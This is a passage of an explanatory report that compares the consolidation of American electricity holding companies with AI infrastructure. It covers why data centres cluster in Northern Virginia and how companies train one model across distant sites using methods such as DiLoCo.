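In the United States, ownership of electricity companies became concentrated even across areas that no power line connected. Supplying electricity took a great deal of capital, which small-town companies found expensive to raise. A holding company, whose business is owning controlling shares in other companies, could borrow more cheaply and lend its engineers to all of them. In 1912 Insull's Middle West Utilities controlled companies serving 140 small towns in southern Indiana. By the mid-1920s his holding companies served thirty-two states and produced an eighth of the nation's electricity and gas. Between 1922 and 1927 the number of operating companies, which generate and deliver power, fell from 6,355 to 4,409, while the number of electricity holding companies rose from 102 to 180.

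Holding companies let promoters control a large system with little money of their own, because most of the capital came from investors without votes. Suppose an operating company has $100 million of capital. Half comes from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend but carry no vote, and a quarter from voting ordinary shares. Whoever buys half of those votes, plus one, controls the company for about $12.5 million. If the buyer is a company financed in the same proportions, someone can control it for an eighth of that sum, or about $1.6 million. Adding another holding company on top reduces the price again.

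| Company | Total capital | Voting shares | Cost of half the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | $100 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Middle holding company | $12.5 million | $3.1 million | $1.6 million |
| Top holding company | $1.6 million | $0.39 million | $0.20 million |

A promoter with about $200,000 therefore controls $100 million of power stations and lines. In practice, control could require less than half the votes at each level. *The Future of the Interstate Power Holding Company* (Rutledge, 1935), by a law dean who later joined the Supreme Court, puts the usual requirement at 20 to 25% of the votes when a company has many small shareholders.

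The same structure multiplied profits and losses. Suppose that bonds pay 5%, preferred shares pay 6% and each company distributes all its profit. If the operating company earns $6 million before these payments, its ordinary shareholders get a return of 8%. The middle company's ordinary shareholders get 16%, and the top company's get 48%. If the operating company's earnings fall by 10%, the return for the top company's ordinary shareholders drops to under 10%. If earnings fall by more than 12.5%, the top company can no longer pay its preferred dividends in full.

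Actual pyramids were less extreme but still let investors control large assets with little money. Cudahy and Henderson cite an estimate that Insull controlled at least $500 million of assets in 1930 with about $27 million, or 5.4%. They note that other estimates differ widely, partly because share prices rose so much in the 1920s. Rutledge describes another group in which capitalists with less than $300 million dominated corporations with over $3 billion.

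By the late 1920s the 16 largest holding companies controlled more than 75% of American generation. Three groups, Electric Bond and Share, the United Corporation and the Insull companies, controlled about half. Rutledge, who was arguing for a bill to break up the groups, saw no operating reason to connect plants in Colorado with others in Missouri, Illinois and Maine. He thought regional systems made sense, but that only financial considerations favoured national ones. The groups' defenders pointed to cheaper capital and better engineering, but neither benefit required power to travel between a group's plants, so they don't weaken his point about transmission.

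State commissions could regulate the operating companies but not the holding companies that controlled them. The Federal Trade Commission, which investigated the industry from 1928 to 1935, found that holding companies charged their subsidiaries for management and other services, sometimes at a profit of 50% to over 300% of their cost. A subsidiary could count these fees as expenses when a commission set its prices, and a commission in one state had little chance of checking the accounts of a company in another.

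American electricity generation fell by 14% between 1929 and 1932, and Insull's group collapsed in 1932. Its 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders lost money almost entirely on its holding companies and investment trusts. The operating companies fared much better.

### The 1935 Act and open access to the lines

Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission to limit each holding company to a single integrated utility system and to remove unnecessary corporate layers. A companion law covered wholesale sales across state lines, which states had been unable to regulate since a 1927 U.S. Supreme Court ruling. Cudahy and Henderson report that the Commission's orders split the three largest groups into about 45 regional, state or local companies. If the three groups had equal shares of half the industry, they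 added 0.083 to the national Herfindahl index, while 45 equal successors would have added 0.006. The Act reduced the concentration of ownership without moving power stations or making transmission more expensive.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 reduced concentration across the country but left local monopolies in place under state regulation, so households still had only one supplier. The Act may also have hurt investors. Paul Mahoney, a law professor, found that the share prices of both holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when events in Congress made the Act more likely. He takes this as evidence that the subsidiaries' other shareholders had benefited from having a controlling owner. It isn't evidence that customers had benefited too, because overcharging them could also make a subsidiary worth more to its shareholders.

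Competition between generators required a different reform. A town that wanted cheaper power from a distant plant had to receive it over lines owned by a utility that also sold power, and that utility could refuse to carry it. The "common carrier" provisions in the original 1935 bill would have required utilities to carry electricity for others. Rutledge thought Congress could remove these provisions without harming the bill's main purpose, and Congress removed them.

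Until about 1970, ever-larger generating units kept reducing costs, so there was little pressure to let other generators compete. When those gains seemed to run out, economists began to argue that if any natural monopoly remained, it was in transmission, not generation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, laws of 1978 and 1992 exempted certain independent generators from the Act's restrictions, and Congress repealed the Act in 2005. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered utilities under its jurisdiction to open their lines to other sellers on the same terms they gave themselves. Utilities generated 97% of American electricity in 1979. Independent producers now generate roughly 40%, partly because some states also made or encouraged utilities to sell their plants. The right to use a line mattered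 as much to these competitors as the cost of sending power along it.

### Comparing electricity with AI

Customers use up electricity, and some is lost on the way, so every extra kilowatt-hour requires more generation. Copying a model's weights doesn't use them up, so a kilowatt-hour is more like a model's answer, which takes chips and power to produce. But sending answers costs so little that inference for ordinary text requests never had a distance limit like Edison's one mile, and cheaper transmission can't transform it as high voltage transformed electricity.

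Copying weights also creates a kind of competitor that Insull never faced. A company with enough suitable chips can match a frontier model by obtaining its weights, whereas matching Insull's Fisk Street station required building another power station.

The comparison with electricity works better for load factor. Chips, like generators, cost a lot even when they are idle, and people make most of their requests while awake. Suppose Texas and India, whose clocks are about half a day apart, each need 1,000 racks for ten hours a day. If the two periods don't overlap, one data centre with 1,000 racks can serve both. An operator can also use quiet hours for training, whereas Insull had to find customers who wanted power at those times. These savings favour large pools of chips with varied users. As with the British grid, many companies can share a pool, in this case by renting chips.

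Open access is harder to apply to AI. A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever plant generates it, so a line can carry power from many sellers to buyers who have no reason to prefer one plant over another. AI models differ in quality, and a customer who wants the best one can't substitute any other. The internet also carries a small developer's answers as readily as a large company's, so the connection usually isn't what keeps the small developer out. An AI version of the 1996 order would have to cover what competitors lack, perhaps by requiring the owners of chips or frontier models to serve rivals on equal terms.

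## Northern Virginia and the location of American data centres

Northern Virginia, the suburbs and countryside near Washington, D.C., has more data-centre capacity than any other market in the world. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, puts its share at 13% of reported operating capacity worldwide and 25% in the Americas. Sending data is so cheap that most of these machines could serve the same customers from Ohio. Low transport costs therefore let companies cluster their data centres, but they don't explain why so many chose Northern Virginia.

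### How the cluster grew

The internet consists of separately owned networks that have to connect somewhere to exchange traffic. In 1992 a group of network companies set up one of the first big exchange points, MAE-East, in the Washington suburbs. By the end of the decade the data-centre company Equinix had opened an exchange in Ashburn, in Loudoun County, and many networks followed.

An internet exchange becomes more useful as more networks join. Two networks in the same building can connect with a short cable, while distant ones need a long line or a third company to carry their traffic. Ten networks can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so each arrival gave the next company more reason to come. This is a form of agglomeration that doesn't require workers to move or spend their wages locally.

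Cloud companies had another reason to build near their existing sites. They keep copies of customers' data in several buildings so that a fire in one doesn't destroy the data, and the copies have to match at all times. Amazon keeps the buildings in each cloud region within 100 km of each other, a distance that adds at most a millisecond to a round trip.

JLARC also credits cheap and reliable electricity, available land, nearby customers and a tax exemption. Virginia's sales tax exemption for large data centres' equipment dates only from 2010, so it can't have started the cluster. It was worth $928 million to the industry in the 2023 fiscal year. Companies told JLARC that the exemption strongly affects where they build, though they had an interest in saying so. Most competing states offer something similar, so a state that dropped its exemption might lose projects even if the exemptions, taken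 together, barely change where the industry builds.

Local spending probably matters less. A typical 250,000-square-foot data centre employs about 50 people full-time, though about 1,500 work on the site at the peak of construction. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports that employment rises in cities that get data centres but hardly changes in rural areas. A steady run of projects can support specialised builders and suppliers who make the next project easier, but a single rural site is less likely to support them.

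### Where companies build

Pan Fang and Greenstein (2025), in *Where the Cloud Rests*, used county data on population density, industries and operating costs to model and compare where two kinds of company opened American data centres in 2018 and 2019. Third-party firms rent space to many customers, who install their own machines, while cloud providers such as Amazon own the machines.

Third-party firms favoured cities, despite the higher costs. According to Rice Business' *Data center location decisions focus on cost and proximity, not job centers*, every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 residents had at least one of these firms, while many smaller cities had none. Their customers include hospitals and financial traders, who lose more from delay than most users do. Cloud providers instead put very large sites in a few less densely populated places where land, construction and electricity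 were cheap. Both patterns fit the calculation of the best number of sites, because distance matters more to the third-party firms' customers.

*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo and colleagues, *Nature Cities*, 2026) maps 4,283 existing and planned centres and finds 97.5% of them in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. These areas consist of whole counties around a city or a town of at least 10,000 people, farmland included, and about 94% of Americans live in one. Under the Census Bureau's narrower definition of an urban area, 73.5% of the centres are urban, and most of the rest are within 5 km of the boundary. *Inside the Urban Machine*, a summary from the researchers' university, NYU Tandon, therefore overstates the finding when it concludes that "the cloud lives downtown".

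The researchers then used ten local characteristics to model the number of centres in each of 910 metropolitan and micropolitan areas, and did the same for 2,137 counties. The table gives the factor by which the expected number of centres changes when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much places typically differ. The factors assume that the model has the logarithmic form usual for this kind of model.

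| Characteristic | Metropolitan and micropolitan areas | Counties |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Employment in information technology | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Broadband quality | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Retired coal plants | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| State tax incentive | 1.1 | No clear effect |
| Strain on the grid | No clear effect | 0.6 |

Generating capacity is the best predictor of the number of data centres in metropolitan areas, but broadband is a better predictor for counties. Capacity may also be a proxy for an area's size, because Ancona and colleagues adjusted technology employment for population but not generating capacity. The places where capacity contributes most to the model include New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. In Houston, the capacity term alone multiplies the expected number of centres by almost two million, so the exact factors mean little for the largest areas.

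The Washington metropolitan area has 610 data centres, far more than any other, yet it isn't in the top ten for the contribution of generating capacity, technology employment or broadband. The early internet exchange and the companies that followed it explain Northern Virginia's concentration of data centres better than its current power plants do.

*Study Reveals What Makes Your Community a Magnet for Data Centers* (Edwards, 2026) describes a study in the journal *Cities* that matched each of 212 data centres, run by 11 large technology companies, with four similar census tracts that had none. Variety of land use best distinguished the tracts with data centres from those without. Tracts with extensive fibre had nearly three times the odds of having a data centre, and substations, major roads and technology workers were also more common near the centres. Climate mattered less than the researchers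 had expected, even though cooling is expensive.

Comparing similar tracts is a good way to study why a company picks one plot over another, but it is less useful for studying why the company picked that state. For example, about 85% of the centres were in states with incentives, but the comparison couldn't establish whether the incentives had influenced any company's choice.

### Whether power or data centres come first

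Power plants and data centres could be correlated because companies build data centres where power is plentiful, or because utilities build plants to serve data centres. Ancona and colleagues used an algorithm that infers the direction of influence from which correlations disappear when other variables are held constant. It inferred that influence runs from generating capacity to data centres. But the algorithm did not use dates, and the researchers call its result a "structural hypothesis".

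Retired coal plants offer firmer evidence that data centres go where power infrastructure already exists, because utilities built the plants long before anyone planned an AI campus. Their grid connections remain after they close. Areas that qualify for federal support because of coal closures hold 6.5% of the centres under development, compared with 3.0% of those in operation. Cheap industrial land may explain some of the difference.

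Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, tested the opposite direction, whether data centres lead to new generating capacity, with data on 3,005 counties from 2010 to 2024. The method, double machine learning, first predicts each county's data-centre floor area and new generating capacity from income, economic output, population density, location and year. Counties with more floor area than predicted also tended to add more capacity than predicted. An increase in floor area to about 2.7 times its size was associated with 3.0 megawatts of extra new capacity in the same year (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). With the previous year's floor area, the estimate was 2.2 megawatts.

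Ma also followed counties from the arrival of their first data centre. Capacity additions showed no clear difference in the years before, which counts against the idea that companies went where new power plants were already opening. In the third year after arrival, about the time it takes to build a plant, the estimated effect rose to 1,620 megawatts. However, the interval ran from −282 to 3,522, so the data are compatible with no effect.

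The estimate for the third year is also suspiciously large. The average county added about 9 megawatts a year, and the largest addition in the data was 3,185. If Ma measured floor area in square feet, the main model implies only about 35 megawatts for a county that gets its first 100,000-square-foot building. Estimates for later years are more precise, and Ma concludes that the full response takes about five years.

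Even a precise estimate would not show whether power plants attract data centres or the reverse. Power plants take years to plan, so a developer can choose a county because a plant is planned there and still open the data centre before the plant is running. The estimated effect was also positive only in the West. It was negative in the Northeast, and there was no clear effect in the South, which includes Virginia and Texas. One reason may be that a county doesn't need its own plant. Virginia belongs to a grid that spans several eastern and midwestern states, and Ma had no data on imported power or plant closures.

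In Virginia, at least, data centres are now driving plans for new power plants. Electricity demand there was flat from 2006 to 2020. A forecast commissioned by JLARC projects that it will double within ten years if nothing constrains it, mainly because of data centres. Virginia would need a new large gas plant every two years for 15 years to meet half of that unconstrained demand, even setting aside the state's clean-energy law. Existing power lines and plants probably attract the first data centres, whose demand then leads utilities to build more, though not necessarily in the same county.

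### Connection waits and local opposition

A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, but the wait between choosing a site and having electricity for it, known as time to power, can be much longer. Large customers of Dominion Energy, Northern Virginia's main utility, used to wait three to four years for a connection. The company then said that a surge in requests would add one to three years, for a total of up to seven (Axios, 2024). The longer wait applied only to centres that needed more than 100 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024).

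By February 2026, customers had asked Dominion for about 70,000 megawatts, of which some 45,000 had no connection date, according to Virginia Business. Data centres on the company's system drew about 4,000 megawatts at their 2025 peak, according to Blackwell (2026), a Dominion director. News From The States reports that Dominion handles about ten requests at a time and caps each project at 300 megawatts. Each batch is therefore limited to about 3,000 megawatts, and the undated requests would fill at least 15 batches. Some of the requested projects will never be built, since developers can apply in several places and build in one.

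Data centres also lack the advantage that Samuel Insull saw in Chicago's railways, whose demand filled his generators' idle hours. Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, gives the industry's load factor as about 90%, so each new centre adds nearly its full demand to the system's peak.

Residents' opposition has become another obstacle. OK Energy Today's *Findings of a data center study* (2026) describes an analysis of 150,000 local government meeting transcripts, which found that dealings over data-centre projects rose by 900% between 2023 and 2026. Yue and Zeng cite a public database of more than 1,200 actions since early 2024, including zoning fights, campaigns and temporary bans. Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026), a summary of research by the property firm JLL, reports that only 14% of Americans support a data centre in their own community.

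Loudoun County used to let companies build data centres on suitably zoned land without special permission. The property firm CBRE (2025) reports that the county had ended this right by mid-2025. Virginia has also taxed electricity use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour since July 2026. A 100-megawatt centre running at 90% of capacity would pay about $8.7 million a year in tax.

Companies still want to be in Northern Virginia. In the first half of 2026, only 0.24% of the region's rentable capacity was vacant (CBRE, 2026), and Amazon bought another 122 acres in Loudoun. Much of the overflow has gone to nearby counties. Neighbouring Prince William County had only a few data centres in 2016 and now has more than 1.5 gigawatts of capacity (Rabb and Banister, 2026). Further south, in Stafford County, a developer is building a one-gigawatt campus of 19 buildings. Economists expect this pattern when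 crowding is local.

### Dispersal or new clusters

Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data-centre construction for the first time in the first half of 2026. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) gives the operating capacity in its eight main markets, and CBRE's market report (2026) gives the construction figures.

| Market | Operating (megawatts) | Share | Under construction (megawatts) | Share if all projects finish |
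|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 4,497 | 41% | 2,420 | 38% |
| Atlanta | 1,803 | 17% | 2,882 | 25% |
| Six other markets | 4,603 | 42% | 2,179 | 37% |

Northern Virginia's share would fall slightly, but the two leaders' combined share would rise from 58% to 63%. The Herfindahl index across the eight markets, now 0.24, would end up between 0.23 and 0.25, depending on how the remaining projects divide among the other six. Within this group, a second cluster is catching up with the first, and site concentration hardly changes. Atlanta may soon meet the same limits. The Real Deal's *Atlanta tops the nation in data center space under construction* (2026) attributed slower growth there to community opposition, supply problems and power shortages.

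CBRE's figures for the eight markets cover only space for rent in established hubs. JLL counts 66 gigawatts under construction across North America, about nine times CBRE's total. Companies are building 28 of those gigawatts for their own use. Steele reports that 77% of capacity under development is in "frontier" markets such as West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas. Texas now has 26 gigawatts built or under construction, twice as much as Virginia.

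In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, Seets and Radde (2026) found that 67% of planned centres are in rural areas, compared with 13% of operating ones. This seems to contradict the map in *Nature Cities*, which uses the same commercial database, mainly because Pew counts fields on the edge of a metropolitan area as rural. The Daily Yonder (2026), a rural news outlet, classified sites by whole county and found only 12% of current projects outside metropolitan areas, compared with 6% of operating centres. Most of the new "rural" sites are therefore probably on the outskirts of cities.

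Pew also reports that about 39% of planned data centres are in counties that have none, yet nine in ten data centres are within five miles of another. Virginia has 13% of the country's operating centres and 18% of the planned ones. Some planned centres may never open, since the count includes sites where a developer has only bought land. On this evidence, several new clusters are forming in the United States, while the oldest one keeps growing and spreading into surrounding counties.

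### What differs for AI campuses

Most of the location studies cover data centres in general. Pan Fang and Greenstein's data predate the AI boom, and Ma's floor areas don't distinguish AI from other computing. Ancona and colleagues count a small server building in a city and a gigawatt campus as one centre each, which can be misleading. In their capacity figures, the average centre in Louisiana draws 306 megawatts but the median is about 4, so a few enormous sites hold nearly all of the state's capacity.

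The finding that third-party centres cluster in urban areas is the least likely to apply to AI training, because training has no nearby customers waiting for a response. JLARC thinks remote parts of Virginia, which struggle to attract ordinary data centres, could compete for training if they have power and large, flat sites. Older network hubs may also become less attractive locations. CBRE reports that companies announced over 20,000 miles of new fibre routes in 2026, partly to connect new AI sites to existing hubs.

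Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, conclude that AI is replacing scattered sites near users with large clusters near abundant power. Their evidence is weaker than a count of buildings, because they used language models to infer likely sites from company reports, policy documents and news. The older industry was also fairly concentrated, with a quarter of all capacity in the Americas in Northern Virginia.

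Serving AI requests could bring some data-centre construction back to cities. CBRE expects demand to shift towards sites of 25 to 75 megawatts near users as new applications appear, but it is a property firm and earns money from such sites. With current language models, operators have little reason to pay to be closer to users.

### Owners inside the clusters

A few companies dominate Northern Virginia's data centres. In 2025, 7 of Dominion's 54 data-centre customers accounted for 72% of the industry's electricity demand, according to Blackwell. The Herfindahl index by customer was therefore at least 0.076, about four times what it would be if all 54 were equal in size. Some of these customers rent space to other companies, so the index doesn't measure who controls the computing.

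Nationally, the ten largest providers run 34% of data centres, and the largest runs 8%. Ancona and colleagues also found that in 52% of the areas with data centres, a single provider runs more than half of them. This is weak evidence of local monopoly, because an area with only one data centre counts automatically and a customer in one city can usually rent from a data centre in another.

New clusters don't necessarily have new owners, but ownership may affect the number of sites. Pan Fang and Greenstein expected cloud providers to make more of the location decisions as customers stopped running their own machines. Those providers prefer a few very large sites, so having fewer owners could reduce the number of locations even if the cost of sending data stayed the same.

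## One company training a model across distant sites

Training doesn't have to happen near customers, but the chips have usually had to be near one another, so the electricity available at one campus has limited the size of a training run. A company can get around this limit by training one model across several linked campuses. How far apart the campuses can be depends on how much data they exchange and how often.

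### Data parallelism

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The simplest way to divide this work between sites is data parallelism. Every site has its own copy of the whole model and processes a share of each batch, and the sites average their gradients before changing any weights:

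g = (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₙgₙ) / B

Here g₁ is the gradient at the first site, b₁ is the number of examples that site processed, and B is the number in the whole batch. Every site then makes the same update, in which η (the learning rate) sets the size of the adjustment:

new weights = old weights − η·g

Suppose two sites split a batch of 1,000 examples to update a single weight. One site processes 600 examples and gets a gradient of 0.2, while the other processes 400 and gets 0.7. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.4. If the learning rate η is 0.01, both sites lower the weight by 0.004 and their copies stay identical. If the sites didn't exchange gradients, one would lower the weight by 0.002 and the other by 0.007. After thousands of steps, the company would have two different models, each trained on only part of the data.

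The gradient has one number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Each site must also wait for the slowest one. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) reports that inside a single campus, too, the slowest messages largely determine how fast very large training runs go. The paper describes a network that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest clusters. It can connect well over 100,000 chips, and it spreads data over many routes at once so that one congested or broken link doesn't stall the run.

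Developers also divide the model itself, giving different chips different layers (pipeline parallelism) or different parts of the same calculation (tensor parallelism). The chips then pass partial results to one another many times within a step. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that even tens of metres of extra fibre cause a measurable delay. Fifty metres adds a quarter of a microsecond, so a million such delays in a row add a quarter of a second. Developers therefore tend to keep these exchanges within a site and use data parallelism between sites.

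Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 km apart. It split the messages between the sites into chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing, which kept much of the delay from slowing the training.

### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out whether data parallelism could support a much larger run over longer distances. The design uses 10 gigawatts, more than the largest American power plant can produce. It places data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could supply that much power, but uses them to show that enough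 power exists within a workable distance.

The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of 72 chips each. In 100 days they could perform about 100 times the computation that went into Grok 4. The imagined model would have 72 trillion weights, with 4 trillion active at a time, and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The sites exchange gradients once per batch, so batch size determines how often they must communicate. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the extra accuracy is hardly worth the computation. Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from published experiments. It allows synchronisation to take up to 5% as long as the computing, which would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

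| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per update | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Time allowed for synchronisation | 5% of about 5 seconds | 250 milliseconds |
| Signal travel around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Data in one exchange | 72 trillion weights × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
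| Time to send it at 6 petabits per second | 1.15 ÷ 6 | About 190 milliseconds |
| Total synchronisation time | 24 + 190 | About 215 milliseconds |

A petabit is a million billion bits, and 6 petabits per second (Pbps) is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. To exchange gradients, each site splits its own into 23 pieces. The pieces travel round the ring in both directions, and each site adds its own numbers to them as they pass. The completed sums then continue round the ring until every site has all of them. Equipment at each site delays the data by about 28 microseconds, which comes to less than a millisecond for the whole ring.

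An ordinary business connection would be hopeless for this job. At 10 Gbps, a single exchange would take 32 hours.

Digging the route and laying the cable would cost about $290 million, mostly for the digging, and switches would cost another $120 million. Epoch AI compares the $410 million total with $90 billion for constructing the data centres. The larger figure assumes 7.7 gigawatts of computing equipment at an industry average of $11.7 million per megawatt. However, the article's own overhead factor of 1.35, which covers cooling and other uses of power, implies 7.4 gigawatts of equipment, which would reduce the construction cost to $87 billion. The network would cost about 0.5% of either sum. Even at ten times the price, it would add less than 5% to the construction cost, which doesn't include another $150 billion for the racks.

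The assumption about batch size is weaker than the cost estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the same run would need 32 million updates, each taking only 0.27 seconds of computing, and synchronisation could add almost 80% to the training time. More fibre would help, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would still add 9%. The design also assumes that computing stops during each exchange, but NVIDIA's test suggests that a real run could do both at once.

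### Exchanging updates less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) that lets each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. A round has five stages:

1. All sites start with identical weights, θ.
2. Each site trains for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary training rule (the inner optimiser). Site i ends with weights θᵢ.
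3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the outer gradient.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.
5. A second rule, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update θ. Every site starts the next round from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 10.0 and H is 100. After 100 steps, the weight is 9.0 at one site and 8.6 at another, so the outer gradients are 1.0 and 1.4 and their average is 1.2. Subtracting this from 10.0 gives 8.8, the average of the two weights. Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* notes that the outer optimiser usually has momentum, so it also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds. In the DiLoCo experiments, this produced much better models than plain averaging.

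DiLoCo makes one exchange in those 100 steps where data parallelism would have made 100, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. A larger H cuts traffic more, but the copies drift further apart before the sites combine them.

DiLoCo still sends each update in one burst, so the chips have to wait unless the link has high bandwidth during the burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. The sites can also send each change in 4 bits instead of 16. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that together these methods reduce the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100. Separate owners can use them to pool their chips over the internet, but a company with several campuses benefits too.

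If the sites in the ten-gigawatt design exchanged one full update every 24 steps and spread the traffic evenly over that time, each link would need about 10 terabits per second instead of 6,000. Exchanging less often reduces the requirement by a factor of 24, and sending data continuously instead of 4% of the time reduces it by another factor of 25. A single transatlantic cable like MAREA could carry 20 times what each link would then need. But nobody has published a test of DiLoCo on a model anywhere near 72 trillion weights.

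### Decoupled DiLoCo

In these earlier versions, all the sites had to stay synchronized, so a fault at one could stop the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. The method divides the chips into groups called learners, which may be at different sites. Each learner trains continuously and sends fragments of its weights to a coordinating program. The program waits briefly for late fragments, then combines whatever has arrived, giving more influence to learners that have processed more data. A learner that breaks down catches up later by copying recent weights from a working one.

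This matters for very large runs because some chip is nearly always failing. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated such failures and calculated goodput, the share of available chip time spent on useful training. An "elastic" system can drop the group of chips containing a fault and continue training after a short pause.

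| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One elastic learner | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

With 2.4 million chips, sixteen learners do more than twice as much useful work as one. But the researchers chose the failure rate arbitrarily, and their physical experiments used only thousands of chips. The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. A chart in Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% goodput with 27% for conventional training. In the paper, the 27% is for a system that isn't elastic, and an elastic one reaches 58% with the same 1.2 million chips.

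The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. With 5 billion weights and no simulated failures, the model trained with eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the one trained with data parallelism. Results were also similar at 9 billion weights, the largest size in this comparison. Sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight on some tests with a smaller model, so the arrangement with the highest goodput may slightly reduce quality. Using 4-bit updates barely changed the error on held-out data, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%.

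None of the gain in goodput depends on distance. A company could divide a single campus into sixteen learners and get the same protection from failures. But once it has done so, it can move some of the learners to another state with much less change to its training method than it would have needed before.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also tested the method over real distances. They trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism across the same sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

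According to Douillard, the links carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centres can usually provide. At that speed, a full 16-bit update for the model takes 38 to 96 seconds to send. The paper's other experiments sent updates in fragments, each a twenty-fourth of the whole. A fragment of that size would take 1.6 to 4 seconds and could be sent while the chips keep computing. The researchers call the comparison with data parallelism "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. The test is therefore better evidence that slow links are enough to train a model of this size than that DiLoCo beats data parallelism on a network like the one Epoch AI designed.

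Another experiment tested chips that are free for only part of the day. The researchers trained a model with 2 billion weights on four learners and sometimes added up to twelve more. With all twelve, the run took 62% as long as on four learners alone, compared with 80% for data parallelism. The 62% is almost exactly what they would expect if switching the extra chips in and out caused no delay. A company could therefore add data centres in other time zones to a run during their quiet hours.

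### What companies have built

Google started with campuses close together. *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an older SemiAnalysis report, describes three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. SemiAnalysis expected them to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. A signal crosses 50 miles of fibre in 0.4 milliseconds, so distance would hardly slow such a cluster.

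In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected two sites much further apart, its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles apart. A signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel that distance one way. The sites use a network built for AI instead of sharing one with Microsoft's other cloud services, and the company added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year, according to TechInformed.

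It is less clear whether one synchronised training run spans both sites. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites" supporting a single job. Microsoft's technical account, *Infinite scale* (2025), says that training now consists of several kinds of work, which the network lets the company allocate among sites as needed. For example, one site could generate practice problems while another trains on them, which requires much less communication than splitting every batch between the sites. The Wisconsin campus was also unfinished when Microsoft announced the link. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026) reported its completion in June 2026.

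This looser kind of work is becoming a larger part of training. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt tasks and the developer uses the results to adjust the weights. The attempts are a form of inference, so they can run at distant sites that receive new weights from time to time. Epoch AI's design covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, because that stage is the hardest to spread out.

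Pre-training across continents would be harder still. Light takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles through fibre, but for a large model, bandwidth would be a bigger obstacle than this delay. Sending an update for a trillion-weight model over a 25 Gbps link would take almost 11 minutes at 16 bits per weight, or under 3 minutes at 4 bits. Exchanging updates after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time, but a company that exchanged them rarely could perhaps put its clusters on different continents without a dedicated cable.

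### Why companies still prefer large campuses

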